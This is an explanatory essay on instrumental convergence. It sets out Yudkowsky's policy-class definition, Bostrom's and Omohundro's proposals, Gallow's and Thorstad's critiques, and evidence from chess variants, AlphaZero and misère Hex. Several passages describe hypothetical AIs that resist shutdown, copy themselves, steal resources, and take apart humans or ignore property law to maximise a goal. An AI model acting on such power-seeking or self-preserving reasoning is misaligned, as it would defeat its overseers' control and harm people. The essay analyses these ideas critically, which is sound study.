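# Convergent behaviours: which ones hold across goals and levels of ability, and how to test for them

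## What does it mean to call a behaviour convergent?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will often do similar things to achieve them. Writers on artificial intelligence use the idea to predict what a capable machine would do even when nobody knows its goal in any detail. They usually predict that it would try to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources.

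The reasoning works just as well outside AI. In the Arbital article *Instrumental convergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine landing on a distant planet and finding a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed in places by superconducting cables, which carry high-voltage current without resistance. The visitor doesn't know whether the builders wanted cars, computers or something else, but she would still conclude that somebody built the structure on purpose. She could also give a decent explanation of the cables, since many projects need to move energy from one place to another, and a superconductor looks like an efficient way to do it.

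The argument depends on means varying less than goals. Yudkowsky compares making diamonds with making paperclips. The products have almost nothing in common, since a diamond may contain no iron, but the best way to transport energy is probably the same for making both. Although he admits that nobody knows whether superconductors are the best way, any better method would also serve both factories.

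### Goals, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for the results it expects from them. Its *final goal* is what it values for its own sake. *Instrumental behaviour* is behaviour it chooses because it helps achieve some further goal. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and a means for another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that humans often seem to place final value on their own survival. A designer could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its survival, but under a fairly wide range of conditions it would still protect itself as a means to its final goal.

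"Values" and "wants" are loose words for a machine, and some philosophers doubt that they apply. In the argument about convergence, a goal can simply be a ranking of outcomes that the system's choices follow. Economists write such a ranking as a *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or outcome, can also serve as a formal model of a goal.

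In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Suppose its reward function gives 10 if the milk arrives within ten minutes, 8 if it arrives within twenty, and 0 if it never arrives. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, such as which road to take or what to do if the shop is shut. Suppose that driving brings the milk within ten minutes nine times out of ten, and that the other time the car breaks down and the milk never arrives. The expected reward of driving is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Walking always takes twenty minutes and earns 8. Driving is therefore the better policy, even though the reward function gives no reward for using a car.

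*Ability* is how well an agent finds and carries out plans that achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. An agent of low ability might walk because it didn't think of driving.

### The proposals of Omohundro and Bostrom

Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, proposed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk summarising the argument, uses a chess-playing robot as its main example. Being switched off would stop the robot from playing chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so Omohundro expects it to resist once it is powerful enough. He also expects it to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, even though its only given goal is chess.

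Bostrom kept the idea but stated it more carefully. His instrumental convergence thesis says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His separate orthogonality thesis says that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. If orthogonality holds, we can infer almost nothing about a machine's final goals from its intelligence, and convergence is one of the few ways left to predict its behaviour.

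Bostrom and Omohundro both list self-preservation, preserving final goals, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources. Bostrom adds better technology, and Omohundro adds modelling oneself, clarifying one's goals and behaving as a rational economic agent. Their arguments are informal and vary greatly in strength, so each item needs to be examined separately.

### A definition by classes of policies

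Bostrom's phrase "a wide range" doesn't specify how wide the range is or how to determine this. Yudkowsky's Arbital article comes closer to giving a procedure.

Take the set of all policies open to an agent and call it Π. Divide it in two by some simple description: a class X, and everything outside X. In the running example, X contains every policy on which the agent transports matter and energy efficiently, whether by superconductor or by some other means. Now pick a goal, write it as a utility function U, and find the policy that does best by it:

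π* = argmax E[U | π], over all π in Π

E[U | π] is the expected score of a policy, worked out above for driving and for walking, and "argmax" picks the policy with the highest expected score, π*. Each goal has its own π*. If π* lies inside X for most goals, then X is a *convergent behaviour*.

Yudkowsky applies this to four superintelligences. One makes paperclips, another makes diamonds, a third keeps a single button pressed for as long as possible, and the fourth wants a flourishing civilisation of happy beings spread across the galaxies. Their best policies differ in detail, because making diamonds takes different steps from making paperclips. He still thinks all four policies would fall in the class "transport matter and energy efficiently", since even the button-presser would want fortresses around its button and stores of energy to keep them in repair.

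Because four goals are too few to stand for "most goals", Yudkowsky also sketches what a full count would involve. It would start with every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, and keep those that work as utility functions and that a computer could evaluate in a realistic time. X is convergent if at least 90 per cent of these utility functions have their best findable policy inside X. He calls the threshold arbitrary. Nobody could carry out the count, because there are more than 10^300 programs to check, so he asks only that "it sure looks like" the result would reach 90 per cent. The definition makes clear what a claim of convergence is about, but the evidence for any particular claim is still someone's judgement about a set of goals that nobody has inspected.

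The description of X must be simple. Otherwise, anyone could collect the best policies for all the goals on the list, define X to include them all, and claim that they converge. If someone fixes a short description before finding those policies, the claim can turn out to be wrong.

It also matters that X is a class, because we can sometimes predict that behaviour will fall within a class without predicting the specific actions. Critics have objected that superintelligent systems would be inherently unpredictable, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, answer with an example from chess. A person playing a far stronger program cannot predict its next move, but can predict with great confidence that it will win. "Positions in which the program has won" is a large class, and so is "policies on which the agent gathers resources". Bostrom limits his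 thesis in the same way. He expects agents to pursue the convergent values, but does not predict the specific actions they would take to do so.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips without using any superconductors will not lay superconducting cable, even if other agents find it useful. Its avoidance of superconductors is *goal-dependent behaviour*, which follows only from particular final goals. It would take many such exceptions to refute a claim of convergence.

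### Why no separate drive is needed

The definition of a convergent behaviour doesn't require an urge that pushes the agent towards resources or survival whatever else is going on, although Omohundro's word "drive" suggests one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a deliberately bad argument: nobody gets on an aeroplane without a ticket, so everyone on board must be the kind of person who enjoys buying tickets, so any of them would probably buy another if a stranger offered one. The passengers bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the tickets to get them there, not because they had a separate urge to buy tickets.

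Formally, the best policy for an agent may involve X even if X appears nowhere in the agent's utility function. A separate reward for X could even interfere with the agent's goal. In the Arbital article's example, a paperclip maker that also valued resources for their own sake might keep its steel instead of bending it into paperclips.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for a related reason. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans, but no one would say that humans have a drive to file taxes.

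Separate drives do exist, however. Humans are curious even about things that will never be useful to them. Yudkowsky attributes this to natural selection, which gave our ancestors a liking for information because for a long time they could not reason about its value. He allows that some ways of developing AI could have similar results. He also describes how a system might come to seek computing power without understanding why it helps: programmers add some, the system does better, and training reinforces whatever behaviour accompanied the improvement.

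A *built-in drive* is a tendency that persists even where the behaviour serves none of the agent's goals. It can look exactly like instrumental behaviour until the behaviour stops being useful. A traveller who buys tickets only to get somewhere stops when she has nowhere to go, whereas someone who loves tickets for their own sake keeps buying them. An observer who has only watched people on their way to airports cannot tell which kind they are.

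### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Much of the disagreement about instrumental convergence arises because people use the term for claims of very different strength. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates three of them. *Goal Realization* is the claim that attaining any of several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that such agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

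Thorstad has no doubt that money, his example, would help with many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds for it. That does not mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in the modest sense that he hopes for his monthly pay, as nearly everyone does. Hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks fear of failure is only part of the reason, since most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

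Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains both Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, joined by the words "implying that". Thorstad cites several later authors who define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit comes with it. Gallow draws nearly the same distinction. His Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis holds that power, technology and resources would likely be valuable for a superintelligent agent to have, and his Instrumental Convergence Thesis holds that it would likely be rational for the agent to pursue them. He writes that a billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try for it, because the attempt would take more time than the wealth is worth to him and would probably fail anyway. People establish the easier claim, that success would be valuable to the agent, and then draw conclusions from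 the harder one, that trying would be rational. Gallow blames some of the confusion on the phrase "will be incentivised", which can mean either.

One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology with far fewer drawbacks, so it would pursue what humans sensibly leave alone. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so assuming few drawbacks means assuming something about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown. This seems right about drawbacks such as guilt or harm to others. It is less convincing about time and energy that the agent could have spent on the same goal, because greater ability can reduce the time and energy needed whatever the goal is. Bostrom relies on a reduction of this kind when he argues that, after the first launch, self-replicating space probes could gather distant resources with almost no further effort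 from the agent, so even small gains would justify unlimited expansion. That is a separate argument about how much an agent would acquire, and it holds only for an agent that has the technology and faces no serious rivals.

Yudkowsky's definition is stronger than Goal Realization because it is about the best policy, and so compares X with all the alternatives. For an agent that reliably finds and follows the best policy for its goal, the definition comes close to Goal Pursuit. It specifies a degree only if the description of X includes one, so "gathers some resources" and "gathers all the resources there are" are different classes that would need different arguments.

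A utility function is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. In the bank robbery example, that includes Thorstad's scruples, so the best policy by his full utility function is to leave the bank alone. A defender of the strong claim will answer that most of the goals on Yudkowsky's list contain no scruples. Thorstad can reply that nobody is going to build an agent by drawing from that list. The dispute is then about which goals real machines will have, and the definition was never meant to settle that.

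### Goal, ability and environment

The best policy depends on the goal, the policies available to the agent, and the beliefs about how the world will respond that the agent uses to calculate the expected score. Any of these three can vary in a test of convergence.

The word "convergent" refers to what happens across different goals. Gallow's milk-carrier has no use for advanced technology or a large stock of resources, since collecting them would only delay the milk. If the same machine had to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, extra computers would be useful.

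Agents with the same goal may behave differently because they differ in ability. Yudkowsky notes in the Arbital article that two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a given problem in the same way, because weak engines have their own quirks. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising the instrumental reasons they have. For example, an agent that is a program has a reason to want better hardware, because programs do more on better hardware, but it will not work out that reason and act on it unless it grasps both facts. A weak agent may therefore fail to show a behaviour because of its weakness rather than its goal.

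The environment determines which policies are available and what they lead to. If the car in the milk example breaks down three times in ten instead of once, driving scores 7 against 8 for walking, and the same agent with the same goal should walk. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge, and that one that arrives after its competitors have secured everything within reach may have nothing left to acquire. Variation in the environment is also the hardest kind to handle in theory. Gallow can represent every possible desire as a function from ways the world could be to numbers, and spread probabilities over all of them. He knows of no natural way to do the same for every possible decision, so for some of his results he stipulates the decision and then makes further assumptions about which kinds of decision a superintelligence is likely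 to face.

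## How can a claim of convergence be checked by argument alone?

Nobody can work out the best policy for every goal on Yudkowsky's list of programs, so anyone who claims a behaviour is convergent has to reason from a few cases. The Arbital article contains questions and caveats for doing this carefully.

Checking by argument whether a behaviour X is convergent takes four steps. The first is to write a short description of X. The second is to take several goals with as little in common as possible and ask whether a very able agent with each goal would choose a policy in X. Yudkowsky's example goals are making paperclips, making diamonds, pressing a button and building a flourishing civilisation. The third step is to look for a policy outside X that would serve those goals better. The fourth is to consider how broad the description of X is, because a narrow description is much more likely to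 exclude the best policy.

To show that X is convergent, one has to argue that no policy outside X would do better for most goals. An easy mistake is to compare X only with doing nothing. Yudkowsky gives the example of offering a $20,000 plane ticket to someone who wants to get to San Francisco. Buying it would serve her goal better than staying at home, but another seller is asking $400, which would leave her $19,600 for everything else she wants to do.

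### "Acquire resources"

Yudkowsky's central example comes from Omohundro, who argued that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and energy, so an agent with more of them can achieve almost any goal better. The claim is easy to accept for paperclips and diamonds, which consist of matter and take energy to make. A civilisation with slightly more resources could be slightly larger, happier or longer-lived. The button is a harder case, because holding it down takes very few resources. Yudkowsky answers that the agent can always make success more certain. If its plan gives a 0.999 probability that the button stays pressed, a plan that uses up one more star might raise this to 0.9999.

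He then gives a condition under which an agent would use every joule of energy it could get:

for every plan π_i there is a plan π_j that uses one more joule, with E[U | π_j] > E[U | π_i]

Under the condition, any plan that leaves a joule unused has a lower expected score than some other plan, so it cannot be the best. Read literally, the condition also covers plans that already use all the energy, where it cannot hold, so it should apply only to plans that leave some reachable energy unused. The gain from the extra joule can be tiny, but π_j is a complete plan, so its score must already reflect the time and effort of getting that joule. Gallow's milk-carrier fails the condition whenever fetching more energy would delay the milk. Once the milk has arrived, nothing the agent does can change the score, whereas the button could come unpressed at any time.

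Yudkowsky supposes that most of the matter and energy in the reachable stars would make 10^55 paperclips. A policy outside X could do better only by making more paperclips than that without acquiring more resources, and it is hard to see how it could. He admits that someone could invent a strange situation in which it would, but his claim is about what is likely in the real universe. He wants anyone who relies on such an exception for safety to say so openly.

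He names one kind of agent that should acquire only the minimum. Its goals can be satisfied within a limited region of space and time and with limited effort, and its utility function includes an impact penalty, which lowers the score of plans that greatly change the rest of the world. The milk example shows why a limited goal may not be enough by itself. Driving scored 9 there because the car breaks down one time in ten. If the agent can send a second car at the same time, with its own one-in-ten chance of breaking down, the milk fails to arrive only one time in a hundred, and the expected score rises to 9.9. A third car raises it to 9.99. Every additional car improves the expected score, even though the reward never exceeds 10. With a penalty of 1 point for each extra car, the second car would lower the score to 8.9, so the agent would send only one.

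Yudkowsky expects most utility functions written in a simple programming language to lack at least one of these two features. Somebody would therefore have to deliberately build an agent whose utility function has both, and if the attempt failed, the agent would go back to acquiring resources.

Even an agent without these limits would not always acquire resources. The paperclip maker wouldn't tear down a working factory for its steel while it still needed the factory to make paperclips. Similarly, a chess program usually protects its pawns, but it gives one up when doing so improves its chance of checkmate.

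### "Mine with pickaxes"

The claim fails if X is described more narrowly, as "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes". All four agents could use the ore, and digging with a pickaxe produces more of it than not digging. But an able agent would almost certainly have a better way to get ore, perhaps one that nobody has invented yet.

A narrow plan can still be useful in the argument because it sets a minimum. Yudkowsky's estimate of 10^55 paperclips comes from a crude plan to spread as far as possible and turn all reachable matter into paperclips. If the agent is good at making paperclips and nobody opposes it at the start, we should expect it to make at least that many, whether or not it follows this plan. Anyone who predicts a gentler policy has to believe that the gentler policy appears to yield more paperclips.

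### "Obey property rights"

Some writers have proposed that trade and lawful behaviour are convergent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Waser and Hall. Waser argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade help with most goals, and Hall expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically so they could profit from trade.

Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* considers an appeal to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Trading with humans would easily beat doing nothing, since they could make some paperclips for the agent. But the agent would get more by taking the humans apart and using their atoms to build machines designed for making paperclips.

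Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to "trade economically with other humans and obey existing systems of property rights". He sees no way to make 10^55 paperclips under those rules, but thinks an agent could do so by expanding as fast as possible without regard for law or human welfare. He therefore rejects the claim that following the rules is convergent, other things being equal. His argument shows only that breaking the rules seems to work better than any plan yet proposed for following them, not that unlimited expansion is itself convergent. A sufficiently productive lawful plan would reopen the question.

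The result also depends on no one being able to oppose the agent effectively. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, agents trade and cooperate as long as they gain more that way than by taking the resources "by force or other means". An agent that others can easily stop or punish may do best by keeping the law. The paperclip case refutes only the idea that agents would respect property whatever their goals and however strong they were. Its calculation also leaves out any concern for the owners. The builder of a flourishing civilisation might respect their property because their happiness is part of its goal, but the other three agents would have no such reason.

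### The alternative nobody thought of

The search for a better policy is limited by the arguer's imagination, and people may not want to search very hard. According to Arbital, people are tempted to treat an imaginary paperclip maker like a boss they are trying to persuade. The article cites the biologist Robert Trivers's observation that people who deceive others often begin by deceiving themselves. For example, someone might argue that the paperclip maker should keep humans alive because their varied experience could lead to useful suggestions. This would produce some paperclips, but the agent could produce more by storing the information in human brains and simulating a far larger variety of minds and circumstances.

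One remedy the article offers is to estimate how many paperclips the most straightforward plan would make, then ask how the pleasant plan could make more. Another is to imagine a time machine that emits whatever signals lead to the most paperclips, since it has no mind to persuade. The article also recommends studying evolutionary biology. Before the 1960s, biologists often argued that natural selection would produce results that humans find agreeable, such as animals limiting their own breeding to avoid overburdening the environment.

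Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* describes as implausible several reasons an AI might keep humans around, including that it already has enough resources to do everything else it wants. Tipler made a similar argument, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. An agent that meets the one-more-joule condition never has enough resources, but one with a limited goal and a penalty on impact could, so the dispute depends on which kind of goal the agent has.

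These remedies mostly protect against wishful thinking. Someone who expects disaster can make the opposite mistake and stop searching after finding a plan that is both ruthless and productive. The figure of 10^55 paperclips is itself an assumption about technology that nobody has built. Optimists and pessimists also share a more basic problem. The agent is better at finding plans than they are, so its best plan may be one that neither would think of. This makes any claim about a specific method very doubtful. The claim about resources is less doubtful, because even an unfamiliar plan would probably need matter and energy.

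### Descriptions that are too broad

The more we broaden X to cover unknown alternatives, the less the claim predicts. We can widen "mine with pickaxes" to "mine", then to "acquire resources", and finally to "do whatever helps", which holds for any goal but predicts nothing.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments comes close to this. He compares the world to a complicated game in which a highly capable player must choose at the start between "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later". He is confident that the player would prefer the first, surely with good reason. But the second option rules out acquiring anything for the rest of the game, so Gallow's milk-carrier might choose the first just to be able to refuel the car. The one-more-joule condition supports a far stronger claim, that the agent would use every joule it can reach, and it assumes much more about the goal.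 Someone who defends the claim with the opening choice and then predicts that the agent will consume the stars has changed the description of X.

Gallow finds a similar problem in claims about power. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is valuable by definition. He points out that cost-free birthday candles are valuable in the same sense, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. What counts as a cost depends on the agent's ends, so we can't infer from this definition what a powerful agent would have, or whether humans would lose anything when it gained power. Some writers instead define power as having more options. The claim that more power is valuable then has content, but it can be false, because more options take longer to choose from and may cause resentment among those who have fewer.

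We can check whether a claim has become empty by asking what observation would show that the agent was outside X. The answer is obvious for pickaxes, but no observation would show that an agent was outside "do whatever helps". Even "transport matter and energy efficiently" is partly empty, because the best plan for any goal avoids waste that matters to that goal. Most of its content is the prediction that the agent will transport things at all.

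### What the 90 per cent threshold leaves to intuition

Yudkowsky's proposed count of programs would cover far more than four goals, but the result could depend heavily on the programming language, which the Arbital article leaves open, suggesting only a simple one such as a stripped-down version of Python. The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit, so with his upper limit of 1,000 bits, about half of them have the maximum length and more than 99.9 per cent are longer than 990 bits. Depending on the language, many of those could be simple goals followed by code that has no effect, or long and peculiar goals that no human would think of. Our intuitions about paperclips are a better guide to the simple goals than to the peculiar ones.

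The count also depends on our beliefs about which policies lead to which outcomes. If we are wrong about physics, or about what technology could do, we will misclassify the best policies for many goals at once. The 90 per cent threshold also excludes a behaviour that suits 85 per cent of goals, although it is nearly as useful for prediction. The exact threshold matters little if almost all goals favour X or almost none do.

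Even a result of 99 per cent would not be a forecast. Yudkowsky describes convergence as a property of the whole range of possible agents. It implies that developers who want an agent outside X would have to design one on purpose, but it gives no probability that they will try or succeed. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes much the same point in criticising arguments that assume almost nothing about designers. Such arguments show at most that designers should use some judgement. The claim that the right goal is also hard to specify needs a separate argument.

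### Gallow's criticism and a reply

Gallow distrusts reasoning from a few examples. He argues that if we can infer nothing about an agent's desires from its intelligence, then considering the few that come to mind amounts to projecting human-like desires onto an alien intelligence. Yudkowsky's four goals give this complaint some support, because they look very different but are all open-ended. A fairer set would include a goal with a definite end, such as delivering milk, and perhaps one that the agent could achieve only by ceasing to exist.

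Gallow instead draws the agent's desires at random from all possible desires. He proves that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. He also uses a much lower standard than 90 per cent, counting an act as convergent if the agent's chance of choosing it from n acts is greater than one in n. Even by this standard, he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He concludes that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair" and calls for more empirical work.

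When Gallow posted a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?* online, one reader objected that agents with random goals would still benefit from more control over the future, so most of them would seek it early on. Gallow answered that there are two opposing effects. An early move that opens up more choices belongs to more plans, so the best plan is more likely to include it. But plans for gaining power tend to have less predictable results, and under his assumptions, an agent is somewhat less likely to choose such plans. He did not know which effect would be larger.

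The reader then pointed out that the result about pairs of plans doesn't answer the question, because convergence concerns classes of plans. In one of Gallow's own examples, a player can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes and the player's tastes are random. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes, but the first prize is her favourite of all ten only one time in ten, so nine times in ten she should wait on the first day. Gallow accepts this, and one of the few kinds of convergence he finds is a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. He denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or resources.

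To model resources and technology more closely, the reader proposed a world described by a list of numbers, in which each action changes one number by 0.01. An agent can use its first move to improve its technology, and then each action changes a number by 0.1. The improvement doesn't give the agent more actions to choose from, and everything is predictable, so neither of Gallow's two effects applies. The reader expected almost all of the best plans to begin with the improvement.

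Whether the larger steps help an agent depends on its desires. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much an agent likes one possible world from how much it likes any other. If so, the larger steps are no advantage, because the worlds they lead to are no more likely to contain the agent's favourite than the same number of worlds close by. If the agent likes similar worlds to a similar degree, the larger steps are useful, since it can travel further in the direction it prefers. Other commenters on the draft thought that real desires would be like this. Yudkowsky's definition requires something similar, because it excludes goals too irregular for a realistic search to find good policies.

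The reply therefore works, but only by assuming something about the agent's goals. Thorstad concludes from Gallow's results that, in general, nobody can show that agents are power-seeking in any troubling sense without substantive assumptions about their nature and motivations. The assumption that similar worlds get similar scores is fairly mild, because an agent whose preferences changed at random from one world to the next would struggle to plan for anything.

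## What do games show about which behaviours depend on the goal?

Games provide real agents with exactly specified goals, whereas arguments about paperclip and diamond maximisers rely on agents that nobody has built. Many games also have very strong players.

Players of an ordinary game all have the same goal, so the habits they share may reflect only that goal. Good Pac-Man players avoid the ghosts, for example, and good chess players look after their pieces. A better test of convergence is to keep the board and the moves but change what counts as winning. A habit that persists after the change does not depend on the original goal alone. Researchers can also give the same player or learning program a different game. This shows how far a habit carries over, but a new game often has both new rules and a new goal, so it can be hard to tell which mattered.

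### Keeping pieces and options in chess

Chess players usually try not to lose pieces, because checkmate is easier with more of them. But a strong chess program gives up a pawn whenever that makes checkmate more likely. On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses this fact to reject the argument that a program needs a drive to protect its pawns because it would otherwise have given them all away.

His example also suggests how to look for a built-in drive. If a program protected its pawns more often than checkmate required, anyone who noticed could find better moves by correcting for this. Yudkowsky thinks modern programs are too strong for an unaided human to do so, so the check works best when the observer plays better than the program. A program could still have a slight bias toward protecting pawns that only a stronger program could correct.

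Chess players also value *mobility*, the number of legal moves available to a player. Chess Programming Wiki's *Mobility* cites a study by Eliot Slater of 350 tournament games in which neither side was ahead in material after the twentieth move. Players with more mobility won more often. But all the players in the study had the same goal, checkmate, and better players may get both more mobility and more wins. Mobility is also a poor guide by itself. A player in check rarely has more than three or four legal replies, so a program designed only to have more moves than its opponent would keep giving check, whether or not this brought it closer to winning.

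### Antichess

In antichess, or losing chess, each player tries to lose all their pieces. The pieces move as in chess, but the king has no special role, and a player who can capture must do so.

In chess, guarding a piece discourages the opponent from taking it, because the guard can recapture. In antichess it encourages the opponent to take the piece, because the opponent wants to lose the capturing piece and the guard may have to take it.

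In their guide on The Chess Variant Pages, Hans Bodlaender and Antoine Fourrière advise players to "maximize their number of options" rather than throw their pieces away as fast as possible, even though the aim is to lose them. Players should keep pieces early on and move them to squares from which they can reach more of the board. In one example, White should capture a pawn guarded by a rook with a bishop and save the knight for later. Capturing with the knight is the natural move because it gets rid of the knight immediately, but it loses. Even near the end of the game, a player with two pieces usually does better than a player with one, unless the two are knights.

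Options matter in antichess because captures are compulsory. If a player's only legal move is a capture with the bishop, the opponent can offer the bishop one piece after another until none are left, and so win. Pieces are therefore useful in both games, but a chess player can keep an extra rook until checkmate, while an antichess player has to lose it eventually.

Counting moves is no more reliable here than in chess. In 2016 Mark Watkins finished a computer proof, described on his page *Losing Chess*, that White can force a win by first moving the king's pawn one square. *Antichess*, a later post on the chess site Lichess, reports that the win takes fewer than 80 moves. Moving the same pawn two squares, a very popular opening in ordinary chess, loses by force in 17 moves. Yet both openings leave White with 30 possible moves next turn if Black's reply doesn't interfere. Keeping material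 is also only a rule of thumb, since White gives away a rook on the third move in one line of Watkins's analysis.

Mobility therefore still seems to be valuable when the aim is reversed, but the evidence is expert advice rather than measurement. Antichess also differs from chess in making captures compulsory. If they were optional, players could refuse each other's pieces, and mobility might matter much less.

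### When fewer moves are better

Antichess has several rules for stalemate, where the player whose turn it is has no legal move. Under the International rules, the stalemated player wins. On the Free Internet Chess Server, the player with fewer pieces wins. An Italian society for chess variants counts stalemate as a draw.

*Losing Chess Information*, a page of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), gives a position that has a different result under each of three rules. White has one pawn, on a2, and Black has pawns on a4 and a5. White must push the pawn to a3, and then neither black pawn can move. Black wins under the International rules, White wins on the Internet server because it has fewer pieces, and the Italian rule makes the game a draw. The board and the moves are the same in each case, so only the aim explains the different results. A player who saw the position coming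 would try to reach it under one rule and avoid it under another.

Under the International rules, a player can win by having no moves left, so players value having many moves earlier in the game as a means to winning and give them up at the end.

Ordinary chess provides another limit. In *zugzwang*, a player would be safe if they could pass, but they have to move, and every legal move makes their position worse. In a well-known example, White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other one, and neither pawn can move. If it is White's turn, all five legal moves leave White's pawn unguarded, so Black takes it and goes on to win. If it is Black's turn, Black loses in the same way.

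A stalemated player in ordinary chess has no legal moves and gets a draw, which is better than having five moves that all lose. A player in zugzwang, where every available move makes their position worse, needs just one harmless move. Bodlaender and Fourrière's guide calls the king the most important piece in antichess because its safe moves are often needed to avoid zugzwang.

Zugzwang arises because the rules force the player to move, so it does not show that extra options are harmful in general. If the player in the pawn ending could also pass, that option would save the game, and the player could ignore it whenever it was useless. An agent outside games could face the same problem when it has to act by a deadline, but not when it is free to wait.

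### New rules or a new aim: AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns a game only by playing against itself. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained it from scratch on ordinary chess and nine altered versions, using the same settings each time. Eight versions changed which moves were legal, and one changed the aim by making stalemate a win for the player who forces it.

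The researchers compared the openings that AlphaZero favoured in each version using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how poorly the opening habits learned in an altered version predict those learned in ordinary chess. A divergence of zero would mean that the habits were identical. The researchers also estimated each piece's value by fitting a simple formula to 10,000 quick games per version. The formula predicts the winner from the number of pieces on each side.

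| Version | What changed | Difference in openings | Rook, in pawns | Queen, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | – | 0 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate is a win | Aim | 2.59 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | Legal moves | 5.24 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawns may always move one or two squares | Legal moves | 11.89 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | Legal moves | 24.23 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

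Treating stalemate as a win changed the openings least. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, found that it mainly affected certain endgames. This does not mean that goals matter less than rules, because the change only matters in positions where stalemate is possible and leaves checkmate as valuable as before. Antichess changes the aim far more, and turns one of the most popular openings into a forced loss.

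The stalemate version did make one behaviour reverse. In ordinary chess, a winning player avoids stalemating the opponent because it would lose them half a point. When stalemate counted as a win, AlphaZero won 37.2 per cent of its decisive games that way. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this figure is inflated, because AlphaZero often forced stalemate when it could have given checkmate. It scored both outcomes the same, so choosing stalemate isn't evidence that it preferred stalemate to checkmate.

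Knights, bishops, rooks and queens were worth more than a pawn in all ten versions of chess, and their order of value never changed. Their exact values varied a lot, though. A rook was worth almost six pawns in ordinary chess but only three when pawns could move sideways. AlphaZero was trying to win in every version, so the stable order is evidence that the pieces are useful under many rules, not that they are useful for many goals.

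The version of chess in which players may capture their own pieces provides figures for Yudkowsky's pawn example. AlphaZero took one of its own pieces in 52.5 per cent of the games, although these captures made up only 0.7 per cent of all moves. Nearly 87 per cent of these captures were of pawns. Such a move can open a line of attack or let the king escape. So AlphaZero generally kept its pawns but removed one when it was in the way. It also occasionally captured its own queen unnecessarily, mostly when it was already winning. Training gave it no reason to win quickly, so it could waste material as long as it still won.

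Castling moves the king to a safer place, and players in ordinary chess usually do it before they attack. In one of the altered versions, neither player could castle for the first ten moves. AlphaZero still castled to protect its king, but it did so later and played slower openings so that castling would remain possible.

### The same board with the opposite aim

*Misère* Hex reverses the goal of Hex more cleanly than antichess reverses the goal of chess, because the board and legal moves stay the same. In both versions of Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. The first to connect their own two sides of the board wins in standard Hex and loses in *misère* Hex.

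In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on one version of a game and tested them on another. Each network learned a policy and an estimate of who was winning, and used them to guide a search. Its opponent was a network trained for the same number of hours on the test version. A network trained on ordinary 11×11 Hex won all its games on 13×13 and 19×19 boards, but it won none on an 11×11 board at misère Hex, where the player who connects their two sides loses. A network trained on misère Hex won no games at ordinary Hex.

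The zeros alone would be weak evidence, because networks moved from a 13×13 to an 11×11 board also won no games, even though the aim stayed the same. Networks moved to larger boards had an easier test, because networks on large boards completed fewer rounds of training in the time allowed. Still, the 11×11 network won 20 per cent of its games on the 7×7 board and 30 per cent on the 9×9 board. It failed completely only when the aim changed, as one would expect if it was still trying to connect its sides.

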